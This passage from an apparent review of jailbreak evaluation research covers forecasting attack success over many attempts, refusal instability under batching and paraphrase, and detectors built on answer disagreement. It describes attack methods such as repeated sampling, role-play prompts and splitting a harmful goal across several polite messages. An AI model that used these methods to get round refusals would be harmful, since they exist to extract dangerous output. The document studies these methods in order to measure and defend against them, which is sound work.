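| 10 | 9.7 | 0.9 | 11% | 0.96 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 19% | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 56.9 | 67% | 0.57 |

At a thousand attempts, 85% of the successes come from the 90 firm requests. About 88 of those requests would have produced only refusals in the 20 samples.

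The model eventually complies with all ten requests that the variance flags. The variance predicts well what a user can get in a handful of attempts. For a thousand attempts it is little better than guessing, because nearly all the firmly refused requests have zero variance, whether or not the model eventually complies with them.

The spread of the rates matters as much as their average. If all 100 requests had the average rate of 3.1%, ASR@100 would be 96% instead of 19%. If the ninety firm requests had a rate of exactly zero, ASR@1 would hardly change, but ASR@N would never rise above 10%.

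With 20 samples per request, putting each measured rate into the formula would give an average forecast of about 12% for ASR@1000, far below the true 67%. A request with no observed failures adds nothing to the forecast at any $N$, so the forecast can never exceed the share of requests with at least one observed failure.

*ASR@N* suits an attacker who needs only one success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers the opposite measure, which counts a request as broken only if all $k$ attempts succeed. The measure is the average of $p^k$, so it falls as $k$ grows, and in the example the ten weak requests account for nearly all of it. Twenty samples give much more information about how reliably an attack succeeds than about rare failures.

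### What 10,000 samples of one request show

Real models fail on many requests at small but nonzero rates. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. They took one greedy answer to each request and then 10,000 answers at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
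|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of models also changed with the number of samples. The 8-billion-parameter Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request. An evaluator who compared these two models using 20 samples could have wrongly concluded that Llama was safer against a persistent attacker.

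Rare judge errors could inflate such figures. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's refusals. But the other models phrase their refusals differently, so the table doesn't rule out judge error for them.

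Few evaluators can afford 10,000 answers per request. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with *importance sampling*. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its hidden states that weakens refusal, then sample from that version. Each harmful answer $x$ counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_j)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_j)}\,h(x_j),$$

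where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version writes an answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It can therefore rank many requests that look identical in a small test. It requires access to the model's weights, however, and the experiments didn't include models that reason before answering.

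### How exponentials average into a power law

If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $N$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^N$, which falls exponentially with $N$. The average of this chance over many requests often falls much more slowly. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025) found that attack success keeps rising with the number of attempts and roughly follows a power law over several orders of magnitude.

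Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when this happens. Let $f(p)$ be the density of failure rates across requests, and suppose that near zero it behaves like $Cp^{b-1}$ for some positive $b$. For large $N$, $(1-p)^N$ is close to $e^{-pN}$ for the small rates that still matter, so the surviving share is

$$1-\text{ASR@}N = \int_0^1 (1-p)^N f(p)\,dp \;\approx\; C\int_0^\infty e^{-pN}p^{b-1}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b},$$

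where $\Gamma(b)$ is the gamma function, a fixed number for any given $b$. After $N$ attempts the survivors are mostly requests with $p$ below about $1/N$, and the share of requests below that level shrinks in proportion to $N^{-b}$. With $b=0.3$, ten times as many attempts halve the number of survivors.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions the density must have this shape near zero if the average follows a power law. They checked the explanation against records of attacks on 159 harmful requests. On every model, the probability that all attempts at a given request had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average across requests followed a power law on most models. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose average success rose faster than a power law. The attack had broken every request on that model within the allowed number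 of attempts, so there was no group of requests that were very hard to break to slow the rise.

The exponent $b$ depends entirely on requests whose failure rates are close to zero. These requests appear perfectly stable in a short test, so an evaluator who wants to forecast results at large $N$ has to infer something about failure rates too low for the test to measure.

### Forecasting from a hundred attempts

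Researchers often forecast ASR@N by plotting it for small $N$ on logarithmic axes, fitting a straight line and extending it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why this works badly. The points on the plot all come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The curve may also not yet follow a power law at small $N$. In their tests, the fitted lines sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

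A better approach is to fit the distribution of failure rates. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this with a method called SABER. They assume that the rates follow a *Beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Averaging $(1-p)^N$ over this distribution gives the surviving share,

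$$1-\text{ASR@}N = \prod_{j=0}^{N-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j} \;\approx\; c\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $c$ depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ but not on $N$. Each factor in the product is the chance that the next attempt fails when the first $j$ have failed. The Beta density behaves like $p^{\alpha-1}$ near zero, so $\alpha$ takes the place of $b$. SABER makes a forecast in three steps.

1. **Attack.** Make $n$ attempts at each request and count the successes.
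2. **Fit.** Choose the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most likely. A count of zero out of 100 then means a rate that is probably small, rather than a rate of zero.
3. **Extrapolate.** Start from the measured ASR@n and extend it with the fitted exponent:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

For example, if 60% of requests fall within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is $1-0.4\times0.1^{0.4}$, or 84%.

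Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests, using three attacks, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges. With 100 attempts per request, its forecasts of ASR@1000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average and by 6.05 at worst. Putting the measured rates straight into the formula gave an average error of 12.04 points. Increasing the budget from 50 to 200 attempts reduced SABER's average error from 2.3 to 1.3 points. Using only 40 of the requests raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

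The comparison with a weak method makes the improvement look larger than it is. The true ASR@1000 was above 87% in ten of the twelve combinations, and always predicting 100% would have given an average error of about 8 points. SABER still does much better than that. But extrapolating tenfold towards a ceiling of 100% is easier than the prediction a developer with millions of users has to make.

Each attempt in these tests also drew a fresh jailbreak prompt, so $p$ was a request's average failure rate over many prompts. The same mathematics applies to repeated sampling of a request without a jailbreak, but an evaluator would have to fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ again to those samples.

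The result also depends on the Beta assumption, because $n$ samples give little direct information about rates far below $1/n$. Given 20 samples of each of the 100 invented requests, SABER would predict that roughly a quarter succeed within 1,000 attempts, when the true figure is 67%. The rates in that example form two clusters, which no Beta distribution can match. Real rates are probably smoother, but those in a set that mixes copyright requests with requests for weapons instructions could well form clusters too.

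An evaluator can reduce this dependence by sampling the firm requests more. Kazdan and colleagues always give the next sample to the request with the fewest successes so far, and break ties in favour of the one with the fewest attempts. They also showed that, for a simple estimator and known success rates, the best number of samples for each request is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)^{2N-1}}$, where $p$ is the request's success rate and $N$ is the number of attempts in the forecast. This is largest at $p=1/(2N)$, so a forecast of 1,000 attempts should take the most samples from requests with a success rate of about 0.05%. Bernoulli variance is largest at 50%, so an evaluator who allocated samples by variance would take the most from requests that are almost certain to succeed within 1,000 attempts.

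### Forecasting the worst of many requests

ASR@N describes one attacker who keeps trying each request. A developer also has to consider many users who each ask once or twice, in their own words. The risk then comes from the few requests with the highest failure rates, and a small test set may contain none of them.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how high those rates will go. They call the probability that a request produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*, which is $p$ for that behaviour. They estimate it for every request in a small test and convert it to a score,

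$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises with $p$. Under fairly general conditions, extreme-value theory (the statistics of maxima) implies that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above $\psi$ falls along a straight line as $\psi$ rises. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to deployments with many more requests.

Suppose one request in 100 has a $p$ of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a $p$ of at least $10^{-4}$. The tenfold increase in requests has multiplied the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4. A straight line in $\psi$ means that each further tenfold increase multiplies it by two thirds again. The worst of 10,000 requests should then have a $p$ of about $10^{-2.7}$, and the worst of 100,000 about $10^{-1.8}$, or 1.7%. A test of 1,000 requests with 20 samples each would probably have shown no failures.

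To test the method, they used another model to write up to 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true probability. Across their main set of tests, with various models and sizes, the share was 72%. The average error in those tests was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside that range must have been far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

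In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues computed the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of sampling answers. This takes a single pass through the model but ignores every other harmful answer. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per request and searched them for a keyword that suggested harmful instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether it would exceed one half. Ordinary sampling therefore gave usefully accurate forecasts, although the appearance of a keyword doesn't prove that the instructions would work. Developers with access to the weights could use importance sampling instead of computing the probability of a single sentence.

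The forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between an expensive and a cheap model for writing attacks. The choice was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time.

These predictions assume that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. Attackers who adapt to the model's refusals violate both that assumption and the independence assumed in the formula for ASR@N.

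### Whether the curve is a power law at all

The Beta distribution implies that the exponent settles at a fixed value. Biroli disputes this. In the barrier model, the logarithm of the failure rate is roughly normally distributed across requests, so requests with extremely low failure rates are much rarer than under a Beta distribution, and the exponent keeps rising with more attempts. Biroli made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests, and the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off.

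Fitting a fixed exponent to the early part of such a curve predicts too many survivors and so underestimates the risk. When both methods were fitted to the first 100 attempts, SABER's Beta model was off by a factor of about 1.7 on Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.9 on Qwen 2.5 7B in predicting the later surviving share, while the barrier model was off by a factor of about 1.2 on each. The barrier model was also more accurate when Biroli used a stricter judge. This is good evidence against a fixed exponent on these two small models, though both methods predicted the success rate fairly well because so few requests survived.

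Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) report a different departure in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*. For ordinary harmful prompts, success grew slowly, as a polynomial in the number of samples, but it grew exponentially once they added an adversarial injection to the prompt. Biroli attributes such an exponential stretch to the limited number of requests in a benchmark. Once every request but the most resistant has succeeded, the average depends only on that request, and the chance that a single request has not yet succeeded always falls exponentially with the number of samples. In Biroli's data, the exponential stretch began later when the set of requests was larger, as this explanation predicts. The explanation may also fit the result of Halder and colleagues, since an injection that makes every request more likely to succeed would make the last one succeed sooner.

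The disagreement has large consequences beyond the measured range. Suppose 10% of requests survive 1,000 attempts and all three curves have the same slope at that point. For the log-normal curve, the table uses the spread Biroli fitted to Llama 3.1 8B.

| Attempts | Survivors, power law | Survivors, log-normal rates | Survivors, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.006% |
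| 100,000 | 0.2% | 0.02% | practically none |

A fourth possibility is that some requests never fail, for instance because a filter always blocks them. Feng and colleagues extend SABER to allow for this by giving a share $\pi$ of the requests a rate of exactly zero, so ASR@N levels off at $1-\pi$. If 5% of requests were unbreakable, the surviving share would never drop below 5%.

Existing benchmarks are too small to distinguish the power law in the table from the log-normal curve. With 400 requests, about one would still not have succeeded after 100,000 attempts under the power law, and most likely none under the log-normal curve.

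## Predicting failure under jailbreaks and rewordings

A model's failure rate on a plain request is only indirect evidence of how it will behave once a jailbreak or a rewording has shifted the refusal margin. To test whether it predicts that behavior, researchers would need to measure both variation on the plain request and failure on the altered one. Most of the relevant studies measure only one of these.

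### Changed outputs and changed refusals

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the most direct positive result, which concerns the rounding differences that arise when a server processes requests in a *batch*. Kadadekar gave 15 small models the same prompts at batch sizes from 1 to 32, with greedy decoding, and recorded how often the output changed and how often the safety label flipped.

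Across the 15 models, the two rates had a correlation of 0.909, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.97. The correlation stayed between 0.79 and 0.93 when any one model was left out, so it doesn't depend on a single model. Flip rates ranged from 0% to 2.39%. The type of alignment training, sorted into four categories, explained only about 3% of the differences in flip rate (p = 0.942), although a test on 15 models could easily miss a moderate effect. Kadadekar calls output instability the best early-warning predictor of this kind of fragility. It would be a convenient predictor because comparing two texts doesn't require a judge.

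However, a label can't flip unless the output changes. Let $C$ be the share of outputs that change and $q$ the share of those changes that also flip the label. On any one set of prompts the flip rate is then

$$F = Cq.$$

If $q$ were the same for every model, $F$ would be proportional to $C$ and the correlation would be exactly 1, regardless of how strong each model's safety training was. Even if $\ln q$ varied independently of $\ln C$ with the same variance, the correlation between $\ln C$ and $\ln F$ would be 0.71. Both rates are also measured under the same change of conditions, so a model whose arithmetic hardly depends on batch size scores low on both.

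Scoring errors probably strengthen the correlation. In a companion study of three models, automated scoring produced 63 candidate flips. One reviewer read them and accepted 17 as real changes in behaviour. The other 46 (73%) were scoring errors, such as a refusal that was only reworded. In the 15-model study, Kadadekar relied on automated text patterns without a similar check. Such a scorer makes this mistake only when the text has changed, so models with more changed texts would appear to have more flips even if they still refused the same requests.

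The flips don't show which models are more dangerous either. In the 15-model study, 159 flips went from compliance to refusal and 81 went from refusal to compliance.

Kadadekar also tested what caused the flips. On 55 of the candidate prompts, standard serving software changed 25 texts and flipped 22 labels. *Batch-invariant kernels*, routines that do the arithmetic in the same order at every batch size, reduced both numbers to zero. This is good evidence that rounding caused the flips, so they do point to near-ties between tokens, and therefore to prompts near some boundary. But the kernels don't change the model's weights, so a small rewording could still tip a near-tie. An operator who installed them would get a perfect stability score but would have no reason to think the model had become harder to jailbreak.

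The result supports using output changes to find models whose refusals need checking under the batch settings an operator plans to use. It doesn't test the wider hypothesis, which needs two separate measurements.

### Forecasting which models are easy to jailbreak

In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) predict jailbreak success for whole models instead of single requests. They sent 2,622 attack prompts to 79 models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, and collected one answer per prompt from each model at temperature 1. They aimed to estimate the jailbreak success rate against a new model over the full set from its answers to a few of the prompts, called probes.

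They turn every answer into an embedding and measure how far apart two models are. With $m$ probes and $\mu_{iq}$ as the mean embedding of model $i$'s answers to probe $q$, the distance between models $i$ and $j$ is

$$D_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{q=1}^{m}\lVert \mu_{iq}-\mu_{jq}\rVert^2}.$$

Multidimensional scaling, a standard technique, then places the models as points in an eight-dimensional space so that the distances between points match these as closely as possible. Helm and colleagues call this arrangement a *behavioural geometry*. A predictor trained on models with known attack success rates estimates the new model's rate from its position. A combined version averages that estimate with the share of probes that succeeded on the new model.

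In 200 random splits, they trained on 50 models and tested on the other 29, trying to identify the quarter of models that were easiest to jailbreak. They scored the predictions by AUPRC, which is roughly the share of flagged models that belong to that quarter, averaged over all thresholds. Guessing would give about 0.25. The combined version reached 0.84 with ten probes and 0.94 with 50.

Most of the accuracy at 50 probes comes from counting successful attacks. The combined version gave the observed success rate a weight of 84%, and adding the geometry reduced the average error by only 0.3 percentage points compared with the count alone. With five probes, it reduced the error by 5.2 points, because five attacks are too few for a reliable count. The geometry is therefore most useful for a quick first estimate. The result at 50 probes mainly confirms that the success rate in a sample of jailbreaks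 predicts the success of similar jailbreaks.

These predictions don't use variation. The method uses mean embeddings, and with one answer per prompt there is no spread to measure. The definition allows several answers per prompt, and Helm and colleagues suggest that a richer summary than the mean might improve the predictions. A natural next experiment would be to add the spread of each model's answers. A variation score that needs 20 answers to each prompt would have to predict better than the existing method, which uses ten answers in total.

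Helm and colleagues also built a geometry from the answers to harmless prompts in the same benchmark, and it predicted success rates on harmful categories about as well as a typical harmful category did. Predicting from harmless prompts is closer to an early warning from ordinary behaviour than counting successful jailbreaks is. Models from the same developer may share both a style of answering and a style of safety training, which could explain part of the result. It can't explain all of it, because predictions from most probe categories had smaller errors than the average for the model's provider.

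In a second experiment, Helm and colleagues ruled out differences between developers as an explanation by testing one model, Gemma 3 4B, under 100 system prompts. Its attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%, so an evaluator who sampled it under one system prompt would have learned little about its behavior under another, even though the weights were identical. The combined method identified the most vulnerable configurations with an AUPRC of 0.62 from five probes and 0.86 from 50.

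### Contradictory refusals among paraphrases

Rewording a question changes a model's answer fairly often, even when no one is attacking the model. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that, on average, models gave two or more different answers to 15% to 30% of benchmark questions across paraphrases. Some models were much more consistent, but often with low accuracy, so consistency did not show that an answer was correct.

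Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, looked for the same inconsistency in refusals. They started from 2,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, generated five paraphrases of each and kept about 10,000 prompts after filtering. Each model answered at temperature zero, and they identified refusals by searching for stock phrases. Since the prompts are harmless, every refusal is a mistake, and a model that refuses one wording but answers another also contradicts itself.

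Two models with the same refusal rate differed enormously on their main measure.

| Model | Refused | Mean confusion index | Refusals counted as confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.88% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.40% |

The *confusion index* compares a refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model accepted. It combines differences in the prompts' word embeddings, the probabilities the model assigns to those words, and how predictable each prompt is to the model overall. Anonto and colleagues count a refusal as confused if the index is at least 0.75.

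That cut-off exaggerates the contrast. The two averages clearly differ, by about two standard deviations, but the shares above the cut-off differ by a factor of a hundred because it lies just above Mistral's average and far above Qwen's. A more basic problem is that the index's five neighbours can come from any of the accepted prompts, including paraphrases of a different original. The index also rises with the differences between prompts, so a high value may mean that the neighbours were poor paraphrases, in which case refusing one and accepting the others is not a contradiction. The share of original prompts whose own paraphrases drew both refusals and answers would be easier to interpret.

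Anonto and colleagues' breakdown for Mistral gives little support for their further conclusion that refusals of risky-looking prompts contradict their neighbours less often than refusals of safe-looking ones. Among paraphrases close in meaning but different in wording, 27.8% of refusals were confused for risky-looking prompts and 27.3% for safe-looking ones. The share rose to 59.4% for safe-looking prompts that also shared most of their wording with the original, so overlap in wording may matter more than risk. The first two groups contain only about 18 and 11 refusals, too few to settle which matters more.

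The most important finding for early warning is that a refusal rate gives little information about how refusals are distributed across intents and wordings. A model that refuses every wording of one intent can have the same average as a model that refuses scattered wordings of many intents. Each prompt received only one answer, so it is unknown whether repeated sampling would distinguish the two cases. An evaluator could use the data set to test this directly by sampling each original prompt 20 times and checking whether the model also refuses some paraphrases and answers others for the prompts with mixed answers.

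### When random changes make attacks easier

Defences that randomly alter a prompt provide another kind of evidence, because they show which models respond differently after a small change. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested such defences on six open models with 100 jailbreaks, most of them fluent role-play scenarios written by people. For SmoothLLM, they made ten copies of each jailbreak, randomly changed 10% of the characters in each copy, and took the majority outcome. In a separate test, they spread a harmful goal over four polite messages and ran 1,000 conversations per model, with a monitor to detect attacks.

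| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Four-message attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 75.7% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 56.1% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 59.9% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 34.9% |

On Phi-4, the defence raised the number of successful attacks from 24 to 38. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the noise preserved the scenario's meaning but damaged the surface wording that triggers refusals, and that this was enough to change the responses of a model already near the boundary between refusing and complying. They predict that more noise would widen the gap, but they tested only one noise level.

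The increase from 24 to 38 successes could be due to chance. Its p-value is about 0.03, but the audit contains 30 such comparisons, and one or two of them could fall below 0.05 by chance. Unlike the baseline, the defence also both adds noise and replaces a single answer with a vote among ten. Voting alone can raise the success rate, because a jailbreak that works in 75% of single attempts will succeed in at least six of ten 92% of the time. This effect could raise the expected number of successes from 24 to about 30 at most. It can't easily explain 38, but a fair test of the noise would need a vote among ten unaltered copies.

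Phi-4 and Granite, the two models with middling success rates, changed the most under the audit's five single-message defences. Their rates moved up or down by an average of 10 and 12 points, compared with 0 to 3.5 points for the other four models. The margin model predicts this pattern. But sampling noise alone would shift a middling rate by about 5 points between two runs, and it can't shift a rate of zero. A rate of 24% also doesn't show that individual jailbreaks gave varying results, because detecting that requires sampling each one repeatedly.

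The last column of the table is harder to reconcile with the idea that variation gives early warning. DeepSeek-R1 refused all 100 single-message jailbreaks but failed in three quarters of the four-message conversations, more often than Phi-4 or Granite. Four models refused every single-message jailbreak, yet their failure rates in the four-message conversations ranged from 5% to 76%. If results on one kind of jailbreak predict results on another this poorly, a score computed from plain requests is unlikely to predict results on all kinds well.

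### Whether consistent agents tolerate rewording

Rabanser and colleagues measured the consistency and robustness of AI agents on the same tasks. They tested 15 models on GAIA, a set of research tasks that require web browsing and files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent ran every task five times and then received five reworded versions of the instructions that included typing errors and abbreviations. *Prompt robustness* is the agent's success rate on the reworded tasks divided by its rate on the originals, capped at 1.

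Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were generally more robust but often less consistent. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. They don't report a correlation between the two scores across models, but these opposite trends count against a strong positive one, and so against consistency as a predictor of robustness.

The team's online dashboard gives figures for individual agents on the airline tasks. The table combines Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

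| Agent | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 0.872 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 1.000 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 42.3% | 0.423 | 0.737 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku has the lowest score on both measures, which fits the hypothesis. But its figures come from an older version of the dashboard, probably from before Rabanser and colleagues corrected an error in the consistency calculation, so they may not be comparable with the rest. The other three models show no clear pattern, and their consistency scores are very close. Those scores exactly match what three runs per task would give if 5, 6 and 7 of the 26 tasks had mixed results, so each score differs from the next by the equivalent of one task.

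Claude 3 Haiku, which failed about four runs in five, also shows a weakness in both measures. An agent that keeps failing the same tasks is consistent, and a rewording can't lower its success rate much. Prompt robustness also compares only the total number of successes, so an agent that solved ten tasks before the rewording and ten different ones afterwards would score 1. A better measure would count the tasks whose outcome changed.

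Sensitivity to rewording also depended on the task. Most recent models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a good deal on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to the airline system's small set of valid actions, which limits the damage a misreading can do. On GAIA, an agent that reads the question slightly differently may begin a different search and drift further from the answer at each step. An evaluator who measured consistency only on a constrained task could easily overestimate how well the agent would handle rewordings elsewhere. All of these results concern success at legitimate tasks, and an agent's refusals may not follow the same pattern.

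### The comparison still missing

None of these studies tests whether variation predicts jailbreak success better than the refusal rate does. Psychologists call the improvement a new test adds to a forecast based on existing information *incremental validity*. Suppose a model refused each of 50 requests in 95 of 100 samples. Variation would have incremental validity if jailbreaks succeeded more often on the requests with higher variation scores than on the rest. If they succeeded equally often on both groups, counting refusals would predict jailbreak success just as well.

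A full test could start with about 1,000 plain harmful requests that any reasonable judge would want refused. The evaluator samples each one $N$ times, counts the $n$ answers that don't refuse, and computes a variation score $V$. Then the evaluator attacks every request with several unrelated kinds of jailbreak and fits

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{break})}{1-P(\text{break})} = a_k + b\,\ln\frac{n+0.5}{N-n+0.5} + c\,V,$$

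where $a_k$ reflects the strength of attack $k$ and the added halves keep the logarithm finite when $n$ is zero. A second fit leaves out $V$. The evaluator compares the two on requests and kinds of attack that neither fit has used. AUROC within each new attack suits the comparison, because it ignores the unknown strength of the attack.

Using Bernoulli variance as $V$ would add no information beyond the failure rate, but label entropy with partial answers included, or the gap between refusing and complying first tokens, might. If the first-token gap improved the forecast, the reason might only be that it estimates a low failure rate more precisely than the refusal count does. Sampling some of the requests several hundred times would make the count precise enough to test whether the gap still improves the forecast.

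The comparison should also include simple alternatives. The surface features that Larsen used to predict instability might also predict jailbreaks, and so might one answer to each of 20 rewordings of a request.

The test needs to be large. If 100 of the 1,000 requests turn out to be fragile, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.06 either way. Comparing two scores on the same requests is somewhat more precise, but a gain of 0.01 or 0.02 would still be too small to distinguish from noise. Until someone runs such a test, the failure count remains the baseline for judging other predictors, and the results of Helm and colleagues suggest that even a short count of actual attacks is a strong predictor.

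### What a useful screen would deliver

Suppose a variation score that works is applied to 1,000 prompts, 100 of which are fragile, meaning that a standard set of jailbreaks would succeed on them. The score flags 60% of the fragile prompts (its *sensitivity*) and 10% of the other 900 (its *false-alarm rate*). It would then flag 60 fragile prompts and 90 others, so only 40% of the flagged prompts would be fragile, and it would miss 40 fragile prompts.

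The screen would still save a red team a lot of work. Attacking the 150 flagged prompts would uncover 60 weak spots, and the team would have to attack about 600 randomly chosen prompts to find as many. But the team couldn't assume the other 850 prompts were safe, because nearly 5% of them are fragile and an attacker needs only one.

The value of a flag also depends on how common fragile prompts are, even if the screen itself stays the same.

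| Fragile prompts in 1,000 | True flags | False flags | Flags that are correct | Fragile prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 99 | 6% | 4 |
| 100 | 60 | 90 | 40% | 40 |
| 500 | 300 | 50 | 86% | 200 |

As a model's safety training improves and fragile prompts become rarer, more of the flags will be false.

These invented rates are fairly optimistic. If scores for fragile and firm prompts are normally distributed with the same spread, a sensitivity of 60% at a false-alarm rate of 10% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.86. With an AUROC of 0.75 and the same false-alarm rate, the score would flag only about 37 of the 100 fragile prompts.

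The count of 60 true flags also overstates how much the variation score helps. If the evaluator ranked the same prompts by their plain failure rate and flagged the top 150, that list might contain 55 of the fragile prompts, in which case the variation score would have added five.

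## Detecting attacks from uncertain or inconsistent answers

In live traffic, disagreement among several sampled answers to an incoming prompt could also signal an attack. A detector based on this has to tell finished jailbreaks apart from ordinary requests.

This approach assumes that a jailbreak combines a harmful request, which the model was trained to refuse, with a story or persona that pushes it to comply. If the two influences are about equally strong, the answer varies by chance from one sample to the next. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) gives the example of a user who says their grandmother used to tell stories about making napalm. Five answers to that prompt might include some refusals, a recipe and an evasive reply.

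In the margin model, an attack lowers the refusal margin, and the answers disagree only if the margin ends up near zero. The table shows how often five answers would include both a refusal and a non-refusal.

| Non-refusal rate | Chance that five answers disagree | Chance of at least one non-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 41% | 41% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% |
| 90% | 41% | over 99.9% |
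| 99% | 5% | over 99.9% |

A detector that measures disagreement between repeated answers flags a jailbreak that works 99% of the time as rarely as one that works 1% of the time. The more reliable jailbreak also resembles a harmless request, because the model answers both almost every time. A judge that checked the answers for harmful content could catch it, but measuring disagreement is appealing partly because it doesn't require such a judge.

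### The consistency confound

This alarm failed its best-known test, *The Consistency Confound* (2025). Trehan and Chopra estimate that AI did at least 95% of the paper's experimental design, execution and writing. Six AI agents they built on Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed research ideas, planned experiments and evaluated results. Claude Code, a programming agent, ran the experiments and wrote the text. Of their four projects, only this one produced a finished paper. Agents4Science, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted it.

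The system sampled answers from Llama and Qwen models to prompts from HarmBench and from JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless counterparts. It grouped answers with similar embeddings to compute their semantic entropy. This score missed between 85% and 98% of the harmful prompts. Simpler baselines consistently did better, and the results depended heavily on the settings.

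In 73% to 97% of the misses, the model gave nearly the same refusal every time, so the entropy was low and the prompt looked safe. Safety training causes this *consistency confound* by teaching a model to refuse in stock phrases, which removes the disagreement that the alarm relies on.

The result is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The system first tried to show that the detector worked, and tried to explain the failure only after the first experiment went badly. Trehan and Chopra had to intervene because the agents had not flagged degenerate outputs and statistically insignificant results. The conference's reviewers, three AI systems and one person, noted that the study covered a narrow range of models and departed from standard semantic entropy. Pawar and colleagues found with GPT-5.4 that grouping answers by embeddings can hide real differences, so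 the grouping may have caused some of the misses.

### Whether a refused attack counts as a miss

The test counts a harmful prompt as an attack that semantic entropy should flag, even if the model correctly refuses it every time. Suppose semantic entropy flags 10 of 100 harmful prompts, and the model always refused 77 of the 90 it misses. Excluding those 77, it catches 10 of 23, and the miss rate falls from 90% to 57%. Depending on how the published ranges combine, the corrected miss rate could be from about 15% to 93%. The headline figures are therefore weak evidence of how well semantic entropy detects attacks that sometimes work.

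The choice of label also matters for detectors that work well. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a monitor that caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful output, but only 81.5% of all attempts, while flagging 1% of harmless inputs.

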